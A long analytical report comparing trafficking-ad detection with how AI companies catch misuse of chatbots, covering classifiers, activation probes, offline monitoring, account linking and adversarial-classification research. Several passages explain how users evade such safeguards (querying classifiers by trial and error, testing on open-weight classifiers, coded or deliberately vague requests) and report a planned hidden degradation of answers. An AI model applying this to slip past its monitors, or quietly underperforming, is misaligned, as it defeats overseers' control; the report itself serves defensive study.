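Lee and colleagues go further and say that small groups of similar advertisements are usually a sign of trafficking. They base this partly on a figure of four to six victims for the average pimp. But an independent escort who reposts her own advertisement also creates a group of near-copies.

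### When a language model writes every advertisement

An advertiser can now ask a language model to rewrite the same offer with different words and sentence structure for each advertisement. This would cost little and remove the repetition that near-copy search depends on. No published study appears to have tested the methods above on real escort advertisements rewritten in this way.

Nair and colleagues ran the closest experiment, to create a dataset they could share without exposing anyone. They had GPT-3.5 write 7,236 invented escort advertisements, then made about 868,000 advertisements from these by copying each one exactly or removing 1% to 5% of its words. The dataset imitates near-copies well, but it can't show what happens when every advertisement from one operator has new wording, because the copies keep nearly all of the original wording.

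Research on other kinds of text gives mixed evidence about authorship models. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing and style imitation by language models can make authorship checks less reliable. But *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports in its title that asking a model to imitate a particular person fails to evade such checks. These findings are compatible because a trafficker only needs to hide their own writing habits, not closely match someone else's as an impersonator must.

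Rewording by a language model would probably affect each method differently. A keyword list would still catch any listed word the model used, but the advertiser could tell the model to avoid suspicious terms. Word vectors might work better than usual in one respect, because language models tend to use standard spelling, which the vectors cover well. Detection would then depend on what the advertisement offers, and an advertiser can leave out anything customers don't need to know.

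If a language model writes the advertisements, authorship models might fail to link those from one operator because the operator's writing habits have disappeared, or they might link strangers who use the same language model and similar instructions. Near-copy search could also link strangers if the language model repeated stock phrases. Independent escorts have as much reason as traffickers to want a well-written advertisement, so knowing that a text looks machine-written would do little to identify who posted it.

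Researchers could measure some of this with existing data by having a language model rewrite the IDTraffickers advertisements and checking how often the search still finds the right vendor. They could then remove the names and places by hand from a sample to see how much of the remaining success came from style.

Rewriting an advertisement's text doesn't change its photographs or contact details, which can still link it to other advertisements. An operator who wants to break those links too has to keep finding new pictures and changing phone numbers, and the changing numbers make it harder for regular customers to call back.

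## How do AI companies detect misuse of their models?

When a recruiter has a chatbot write a deceptive job advertisement, investigators and platforms can examine the finished advertisement, while the company that runs the chatbot has the request and everything else the recruiter asked. AI companies check some of these messages while the user waits for an answer, and some later from stored records.

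Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a social media post offering customer-service jobs abroad, with free flights, housing and visas. The table lists the defences this request could pass through, although not every model has all of them.

| Defence | What it examines | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The conversation | A refusal, or an answer without the harmful part |
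| Classifier on the request | The request, before the model answers | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model |
| Classifier on the answer | The answer, while the model writes it | An answer that stops partway |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | Usually nothing, unless a second check confirms the alarm |
| Offline monitoring | Stored conversations | Nothing at the time |
| Account linking | Payments, timing and network addresses | Nothing, or a demand for proof of identity |
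| Human review | Suspicious accounts and tips from outside | Nothing until the company bans the account |

### Refusals and classifiers

Companies train their models to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this training with the other safeguards switched off. In some of the test conversations, about self-harm and violence, no single message reveals harmful intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. The request for a job post contains little evidence of intent because an honest employer could send the same words, so the model will probably write the post.

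Current training does not make refusals reliable enough against determined users, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Companies therefore add misuse classifiers, which check the model's inputs and outputs. When a classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second option for the biology and hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. These filters notify users when triggered, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, just after the release, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model.

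Anthropic had planned an exception for requests that seemed aimed at developing a rival language model. Fable would give slightly worse answers to these requests without telling the user. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and within about a day the company replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to a weaker model.

A classifier on the answer checks the text as the model produces it, so the user may watch an answer begin and then stop.

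### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such classifiers. The team starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the harmful ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The team found the harmless categories essential for limiting wrong refusals.

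A language model without the usual safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known tricks for getting past safeguards. Another program generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team also adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

Trafficking researchers had to work out which real advertisements were harmful, but a team that generates its examples with a model knows each label because it asked for a harmful or harmless text. This removes the shortage of labelled examples. However, the rules may still separate harmful from harmless text incorrectly, and real users may write differently from the model.

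Anthropic trains one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second has to judge unfinished text. After each token *t*, it estimates *p*ₜ, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

*L* = *λL*(text) + Σₜ *ℓ*(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where *ℓ* is large when *p*ₜ is far from *y*. The term *L*(text) preserves the model's general ability to predict text, and *λ* sets how much that counts. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as *p*ₜ passes a threshold.

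These classifiers raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Cheaper checks inside the model

An answer written in code can look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that examines the request and answer together. This needed 50% more computing than the pair, so they looked for a first check that could clear most traffic using little computing.

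One way to detect misuse is with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In one paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about eight billion.

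The model must still be able to interpret a disguised request, just as a customer must be able to read a disguised phone number. The model's activations may therefore reflect the request's meaning even when odd wording hides it from a separate program.

Training a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe scores every token. If an exchange turns harmful halfway through, ordinary training pushes the probe to give high scores to the harmless first half too. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the averaged score. A position that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. Low scores on the harmless first half therefore add almost nothing to the training loss, but high scores on a harmless exchange add a lot.

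In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, and the user notices nothing unless the system refuses. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
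| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in compute, but this compares the last of their four designs with the second, which used the most. The saving over the first design is about 29-fold. They also contrast the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, although their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Apart from its better results against human attackers, the final design's main advantage is that it uses less compute.

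The refusal rates count every refusal, right or wrong. At 0.05%, the system refuses about 500 requests in a million. If 50 of the million sought help with weapons and the system refused them all, nine in ten refusals would still be wrong, for the same reason that most flagged escort advertisements are innocent, though innocent users would rarely be refused.

Google DeepMind has also put misuse probes into Gemini, after research by Kramár and colleagues on detecting requests for help with hacking. Their method treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below one threshold and as an attack if it is above a second, higher one. It sends only the doubtful cases in between to a larger language model. This can cost about one fiftieth as much as having the larger model check every request.

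Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over thousands of tokens, a short harmful passage hardly changes the result. One of their new probe designs picks out the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging them all.

### What stored conversations reveal

The classifiers described so far were built to detect requests for help with weapons or hacking, not deceptive job advertisements, so the recruiter's request would probably pass. Offline monitoring can use more evidence, because it can cover everything an account has asked over several weeks.

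This is possible only if the company keeps the conversations. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some services promise to store nothing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude and used such a service to hide the content of their requests.

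Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page explains that leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, work out who is behind it if they can, and ban the accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case in which recruiters used ChatGPT. OpenAI banned a network of accounts that was probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and some members impersonated the police. Some also used social media to advertise work in the city as a "chatter", promising travel, food, housing and immigration papers.

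Investigators at the African organisation would have suspected that these promises could lead workers into debt, but an advertisement can't show whether that happens. OpenAI could also see that users in the network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, fines and loan repayments. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. An AI company can therefore hold evidence of coercion that the advertisements don't contain.

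Even so, OpenAI says it cannot determine the circumstances of any particular person. The people who ran the scams may have been victims too, and banning their accounts does not by itself free them. OpenAI also passed information to the authorities and to other companies.

The investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own classifiers had flagged the advertisements, whether ChatGPT had refused to write any of them, or how many accounts it banned. The case shows that one actor can face both kinds of detector, but it doesn't show how well either worked.

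Other OpenAI reports describe related uses. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes fake recruitment messages among the ways scammers first approach people. Scammers used ChatGPT to make such messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. This supports the expectation that careless writing will become a less useful warning sign. *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes suspected deception by job applicants instead of recruiters. The suspects used ChatGPT to prepare what may have been fraudulent applications for remote jobs, and OpenAI could not determine where the suspects were.

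A company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some actors use different AI models at different stages of their work. Threat reports also leave out misuse the companies didn't notice, and Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. The reports therefore can't show how common deceptive job advertisements are among chatbot requests, or what share the companies catch.

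### Linking accounts

AI companies link accounts for the same reason that trafficking researchers link advertisements. One example involves distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies copied Claude's abilities without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

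In one typical prompt, the user told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. Such a prompt is suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In one campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, one of the three companies.

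The accounts often came from resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and the companies it names are its competitors.

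Links between accounts can mislead, just as links between advertisements can. Two advertisers may use the same stolen photograph, and two AI companies may buy access from the same reseller. A single account can also serve several users. Anthropic found one that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

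Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. It may also require users to verify their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. An honest user whose account resembles a reseller's could have to verify their identity too.

Linking can also expose fraud that isn't visible in any single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and in two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in any single exchange showed that the user was being deceived or charged for messages. The studio also changed internal names in the code of more than 20 versions of its app to defeat the similarity checks that app stores use to link copies. Advertisers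 who reword a template to escape near-copy search use a similar tactic.

### The same request, innocent or harmful

Safety researchers also have trouble labelling requests, because the same words can serve different purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a poisoning might ask questions similar to those of a scientist developing such a drug.

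Anthropic first dealt with this by blocking almost all biology questions on Fable 5. Even so, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions fell back to a weaker model, according to early company data quoted by Interconnects. That upper limit is far above the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters covered more subjects.

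In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still sent there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses as a safety margin. A company can choose this openly because a wrongly flagged user usually just gets a worse answer, while a person whom the police wrongly flag may face a raid or deportation.

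Hacking poses the same problem, because a security tester and a criminal may scan the same kind of network with the same commands. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried to make the labels more precise for a probe that monitors Reflection AI's model Beam. They labelled each request, action and explanation separately instead of the whole conversation, so a harmful request and the refusal that follows it get different labels.

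A language model assigns the labels by working through a fixed set of questions about the company's policy. If an answer is uncertain, the model moves to more specific questions or follows both possible branches. A passage gets a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict. Otherwise it stays unlabelled and serves only as context when the probe is trained.

Alfano and colleagues report that the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that checked the text. They set both to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 users at once. But the accuracy figure covers only passages that were clear enough for the labelling model to label, so the probe's performance on ambiguous ones, where a security tester is hard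 to tell from a criminal, is unknown.

These labels mark what a policy forbids, much as the labels in Trafficking-10k mark what experts find suspicious, and neither set confirms what the writer intended. Trafficking researchers can sometimes check case files, as Lugo-Graulich's team did, but an AI company usually has only the conversation and the account details. In its September report, Anthropic concludes that for highly technical research a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it can't reliably identify the user's intent.

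Companies therefore also consider who is asking. Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has strict filters on biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. As a result, two people can send identical requests and get different answers. The African investigators did something similar when they checked who was behind a job offer instead of relying on its wording.

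### Disguise as a warning sign

A program can flag a phone number as oddly written even if it can't decode it. Anthropic uses the same idea for at least one kind of disguise. Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model, or to get answers that nobody could understand without seeing the request. The classifier can therefore flag the code even when it can't identify what the user wants to hide. Cunningham and colleagues add that some disguised requests become easier to detect once the model starts to answer, because the model reassembles the hidden parts in ways that resemble a cipher.

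Other changes of wording do not count as evidence in this way. The team translated and paraphrased its training examples so that the classifier would recognise the same content in other forms. Blocking every unusual text would also block people who write in code for a puzzle or game.

Vague wording is harder to treat as a sign of misuse. Anthropic's September report describes a researcher who used Claude to redesign toxins. The researcher hid the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins in progress reports, and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague. The biology classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge research on new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned the account for breaking its rules on which regions may use Claude.

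## What does an adversary know about the detector?

A chatbot user who gets a refusal knows within seconds that the wording failed, whereas an escort advertiser may never find out that police software has flagged a listing, or even that the software exists. It is therefore much easier for the chatbot user to find a disguise that works. Since at least 2004, computer scientists have studied how adversaries choose disguises, mostly using spam filters, because spammers also have to reach readers while getting past software.

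### Classification as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) describes detection as a game between a classifier's designer and an adversary who can alter a message before the classifier processes it. The adversary loses something with each alteration and gains something from each spam message that gets through. The adversary looks for the set of changes that would work with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain. A spammer won't rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product, just as an escort advertiser won't hide a phone number so well that nobody can call.

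Naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter, gives every word a weight. Words more common in spam raise a message's score, and words more common in ordinary mail lower it. The filter blocks the message if the score passes a threshold, so a spammer can get a message through by adding enough ordinary words or by replacing suspicious words with synonyms.

In the tests, a simulated spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 point for each word it added or replaced. In another version, the penalty for added words was charged per character. The researchers also built a filter that allowed for these disguises. For each message, this filter worked out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into that one, and took their probabilities into account. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages each filter missed. Without any disguise, the standard filter missed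 94.

| Disguise | Standard filter | Filter that allows for disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, paid for by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Added words defeated the standard filter completely, but the new filter fully countered them. Synonyms fooled the standard filter less often but were harder to counter. Rewording a listing is closer to substituting synonyms than to adding words.

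The new filter had an advantage because its designers knew which changes the spammer could make, how much the spammer lost by making each one, and how the spammer chose among them. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that neither side would know this much in practice.

The new filter also blocked no legitimate messages in the added-words test, while the standard one blocked two. The new filter was built on the assumption that spammers would disguise their mail whenever they could, so it treated a message with suspicious words but no disguise as more likely to be legitimate. That assumption would be unsafe for a trafficking detector, because most of the trafficking advertisements in Lugo-Graulich's escort cases had no disguised phone number.

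When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. After the spammer used certain ordinary words to disguise spam, those words stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them.

### Learning by trial and error

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many attempts a spammer without that knowledge would need to find a message that gets through with few changes. This doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter to see which arrive.

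The researchers trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. They ran a simulated spammer against each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. The spammer sent a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list. The typical disguise changed between 10 and 34 words. In more than half of the runs, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than necessary.

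These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start because the simulated spammer never found a single word that changed the filter's verdict. Those made up 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. On the other hand, Lowd and Meek chose a method that was easy to analyse, and they say that someone who knew the field could manage with far fewer tests. The counts come from simple word-based filters, so they don't predict how many attempts a modern misuse classifier would withstand.

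Even so, they show why access to the detector matters. At one test a second, 9,000 tests take two and a half hours. An escort advertiser who posted one test listing a day would need almost 25 years, and would also need some way to find out whether police software had flagged each one.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues (2010) later extended the result to a wider group of classifiers, those in which either the flagged or the unflagged cases form a region without dents or holes. They proved that an adversary can find a disguise that requires close to the smallest possible change without working out where the whole boundary lies. Keeping most of a classifier's rules secret may therefore give little protection if people can test it freely.

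Lowd and Meek left open what an adversary can learn just by watching, when testing the filter is impractical. They also asked whether knowledge of today's filter would still help after the next retraining. Traffickers can often do no more than watch which listings stay online and hear about arrests.

### Innocent people adapt too

In these spam studies, only the spammers alter their messages. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everybody respond to the classifier. In its opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books to choose pupils. Parents who learn this can buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances of admission.

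Formally, the designer publishes a classifier *f*, which gives each person +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A person with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The designer wants the final decisions to be right about people as they were before any change.

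One solution is to raise the requirement by the amount that people can afford to fake. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and every family can afford to buy up to 30 more. If the school requires 80, only families that started with at least 50 can meet the requirement. The school then selects the children it wanted, but a family with 60 books has to buy 20 that it doesn't need.

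A stricter trafficking detector could place the same kind of burden on independent escorts. They might have to drop wording that attracts customers, or stop using a second phone number, to avoid looking like traffickers.

This solution also depends on a good estimate of what people would lose by gaming the classifier. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose. For example, they assigned a high cost to removing a link to malicious software, because the message would then have no purpose. They report that their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming, and even when the cost estimates were considerably wrong. Nobody has published comparable estimates for trafficking advertisements.

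### When a disguise pays

In all these models, the basic rule is that evasion is worthwhile when the value of escaping detection (*V*) exceeds the lowest cost of a disguise that works (*C*).

A hypothetical detector gives an advertisement 3 points for a code word and 2 for a phone number that also appears in other listings, and flags any advertisement with 4 points or more. One advertisement has both features, so it scores 5. Avoiding the flag is worth 40 to the advertiser. The advertiser would lose 10 by changing the code word, because some customers would no longer understand the offer, and 50 by changing the phone number, because regular customers would lose touch.

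The advertiser changes the word, which lowers the score to 2 and leaves the advertiser better off by 30. Changing the number would also have worked, by lowering the score to 3, but the advertiser would have lost more than they gained.

Now suppose the police change the weights to 1 for the word and 4 for the number. The original advertisement still scores 5, but the advertiser has worse options.

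| Change | Cost | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| Code word | 10 | 2 | 4, flagged |
| Phone number | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the word no longer helps the advertiser evade the police. Changing the number would still work, but the advertiser would lose more by doing that than by being flagged, so the best choice is to leave the advertisement alone and accept the flag.

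With the new weights, however, the detector also flags some innocent advertisers. An independent escort who uses one phone number in several listings and no code word scored 2 before and now scores 4. Like a trafficker, she would lose regular customers if she changed her number. A feature that is hard to change is therefore useful to the police only if it also distinguishes trafficking from innocent advertising.

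The costs can also change. A language model can suggest new wording for almost nothing, and an advertiser with no regular customers may not mind changing phone numbers. If changing the number cost 30 instead of 50, the change would be worthwhile again.

The example assumes that the advertiser knows the weights. An advertiser who doesn't must guess which feature caused the flag. If the advertiser thinks a change will work with probability *q*, it is worth trying when *qV* > *C*, where *V* is the value of escaping the flag and *C* is the cost of the change. Changing the word costs 10 and escape is worth 40, so the change is worth trying if the advertiser thinks its chance of success is above 25%. After the police secretly change the weights, an advertiser who still blames the word will spend 10 and remain flagged. If the flag has no visible consequences, the advertiser may conclude that the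 change worked.

The value of escape also depends on what happens after a flag. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds inspections to the model of strategic classification. If *p* is the chance that an inspection exposes a fake, and *Δ* is the difference in value between getting away with it and getting caught, then inspections lower the expected value of the fake by *pΔ*.

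In their example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or can exaggerate savings, at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted. If the lender exposes 5% of fakes, the expected cost of exaggerating is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the lender checks more often and exposes 40%, without changing how it scores applications, that cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential.

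Once a lender inspects enough to deter cheating, more inspection only increases the number of honest people it wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't discuss trafficking or AI misuse, but police and AI companies also have to decide how often to investigate flags and how severely to act on them.

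### Who finds out, and how soon

Traffickers and people who misuse AI models face several kinds of detector. The table gives a rough comparison, since practice varies between websites and companies.

| Adversary and detector | Access to the detector | Feedback | Cost of a try | Cost of a new identity | Who must understand the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort advertiser, website filter | Can post and see what happens | Often quick and clear | A little time, perhaps a fee | A new account, perhaps a new number | Customers |
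| Escort advertiser, police software | None, unless details leak | Late and unclear, if any | Possible arrest | New number and photographs, lost regular customers | Customers |
| Recruiter, charity's investigators | None | Applicants stop replying | A little time | New account, number and company name | Job seekers |
| Chatbot user, visible refusal | Can send requests | Seconds, fairly clear | Very little, but the company may keep a record | New account and payment method, perhaps proof of identity | The AI model |
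| Chatbot user, offline monitoring | None | A ban days or weeks later, or nothing | Possible loss of the account | Same as above | The AI model |
| Anyone, open-weight classifier | A complete copy | Immediate and exact | Computing time | None needed | The model that the classifier protects |

When a website removes a listing, the advertiser learns that something was wrong with it. Backpage told advertisers more, according to a US Senate investigation described by Catholic News Agency (2017). When someone tried to post an advertisement containing a banned word, an automated system told them not to use that word but let them post with different language. The advertiser learned which word had triggered the filter and could try again immediately.

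Backpage also deleted words such as "teenage" from advertisements and left the rest of the text online, which removed evidence that police might have searched for. The deletions also complicate research on code words, since a word may be missing because Backpage deleted it, not because the advertiser avoided it.

Police software works on copies of advertisements and gives the advertiser no such message. *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads, 7 U.S. states, 2013-2020*, the catalogue entry for Lugo-Graulich's data, lists three collections that the researchers searched for advertisements missing from case files: the Memex archive and two active tools, TellFinder and LEADS. Advertisers who take down a listing can't delete the copies in such collections.

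If police do act, the advertiser may not know why. An arrest could follow from a flag, a tip, a complaint from a customer or an undercover call. An advertiser who isn't arrested learns little either, since police don't have time to follow up every flag. An advertiser may therefore abandon a harmless phrase and keep the one that the software detects.

Recruiters who deal with the African organisation get similarly poor feedback. The organisation can only warn applicants, so a recruiter mainly sees some people lose interest, as applicants often do. This may help explain why recruiters change so little. "These people use the same name for everything," the project manager says in *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online*. But recruiters may also keep their names and numbers because enough people still apply.

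A chatbot user can compare many refused and accepted requests in an afternoon, much as a spammer can with a test account. A refusal doesn't show whether the model's training or a separate classifier caused it, but the user only needs to know whether the next version of the request is accepted.

But the company can keep a record of every attempt. Hundreds of slightly different versions of one refused request are suspicious, even if each would look harmless alone. Lowd and Meek's model doesn't include a penalty for this kind of testing. In practice, a user who risks losing an account after 50 attempts can't plan on making 9,000 unless new accounts are cheap. They can be cheap for a well-organised group, such as the one that switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

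Offline monitoring gives the user much less to learn from. If a company bans an account after a month and 200 conversations, the user doesn't know which conversation led to the ban, or whether the cause was a shared payment card or a tip from another company. But the delay also means the user can keep getting harmful answers until the ban.

**Open-weight classifiers.** Some developers publish the weights of their safety classifiers, the learned numbers that determine the output, so that anyone can run a copy. An adversary can then test disguises on the copy without a company recording the attempts or banning the account. The copy may also give an exact score instead of a yes or no. The thousands of tests in Lowd and Meek's study would cost little more than the electricity to run them. The results are most useful against a service that runs the same classifier unchanged, because a service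 that has retrained it or added other checks may respond differently.

Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers look for faults and measure false flags. They can't do this with Spotlight or Traffic Jam.

A disguise must also work for its intended reader. Escort advertisers lose customers with every extra step. Extra steps don't have this effect on an AI model, which may also be able to interpret text that most customers couldn't, so a user may lose little by disguising a request. However, the answer will be less useful if the disguise causes the model to misinterpret the question or leave out details.

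### The case for secrecy

Moyo and colleagues withheld the platform's name because they feared traffickers would adapt, and they report that others in the field are also reluctant to share investigative methods. A recruiter who learned which groups the investigators watch could easily post elsewhere.

The worked example supports this caution. A feature such as a code word is useful only while advertisers don't know that it counts against them, because avoiding detection is worth more to them than the trouble of replacing it. If a detector relies on many such features, publishing them could make it useless. Secrecy also makes adversaries waste effort on changes that don't help them avoid detection.

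But secrecy does little to deter people. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people respond to how often they believe inspections happen, so a check that nobody suspects deters no one. Police who want to find victims may accept this, because a trafficker who doesn't know about the software has no reason to move to private messages. A website that wants traffickers to stay away has more reason to announce its checks.

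The way a detector works may also not stay secret. Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. They allow that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. Outsiders see few of the decisions that police software makes, so they are less likely to work out its classifier than a chatbot's. But leaks are more likely when thousands of people use a tool, as they do with Spotlight.

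### The case for publication

The American researchers published their indicators. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer (2021) wrote a *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, which the US Office of Justice Programs made public. A press release on PR Newswire (2022) listed all four indicators that had predicted trafficking.

The strongest argument for disclosing indicators is that secret ones can be wrong for years. Investigators had long shared indicators with each other, but nobody had tested whether they predicted trafficking, according to Police and Security News' *New Research Article Available*. When Lugo-Graulich's team tested them, several did not. Independent escorts could offer innocent explanations for many of the signs, but only after someone had told them what the signs were.

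Publishing the warning signs also helps potential victims. A job seeker who knows that traffickers often promise free transport and very high pay can be more careful. The African organisation runs awareness campaigns that invite people to have job offers checked, and Moyo and colleagues suggest that platforms display warnings in job groups. Such warnings work only if they tell people what to look for. The study therefore describes the signs in detail, although it does not disclose where the investigators work.

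An indicator can remain somewhat useful after it is published if avoiding it creates another problem for the trafficker. A trafficker who learns that disguised phone numbers look suspicious can write the number normally, but software can then read it and link the advertisement to others with the same number. Words suggesting youth are easier to drop, though a trafficker who uses them to attract customers may lose some business.

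It is unclear whether the publication changed the advertisements. The University of Alabama's collection includes advertisements from before and after the January 2022 press release, so researchers could check whether the four features became rarer. A decline would not prove that traffickers had read the press release, especially if independent escorts had changed their advertisements too.

### What secrecy costs innocent people

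Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measured one disadvantage of secrecy with data on 20,222 loan applications. They imagined a lender that designs its classifier to allow for the changes applicants would make if they knew the rule, but keeps the classifier secret. Applicants must guess the rule from the results of other applications. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when applicants guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

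When applicants had few examples to learn from, keeping the rule secret raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples, the increase was still about 4 points. Small errors in guessing the rule can have large effects because many applicants change just enough to pass, and a slightly wrong guess leaves them short. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved had they known it. People with few social contacts to learn from were at a particular disadvantage.

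Ghalme and colleagues give cases in which secrecy improved decisions. When secrecy makes decisions worse, much of the harm arises because the lender expects applicants to know the rule and so mispredicts their behaviour. A lender that knew what applicants believed could allow for those beliefs.

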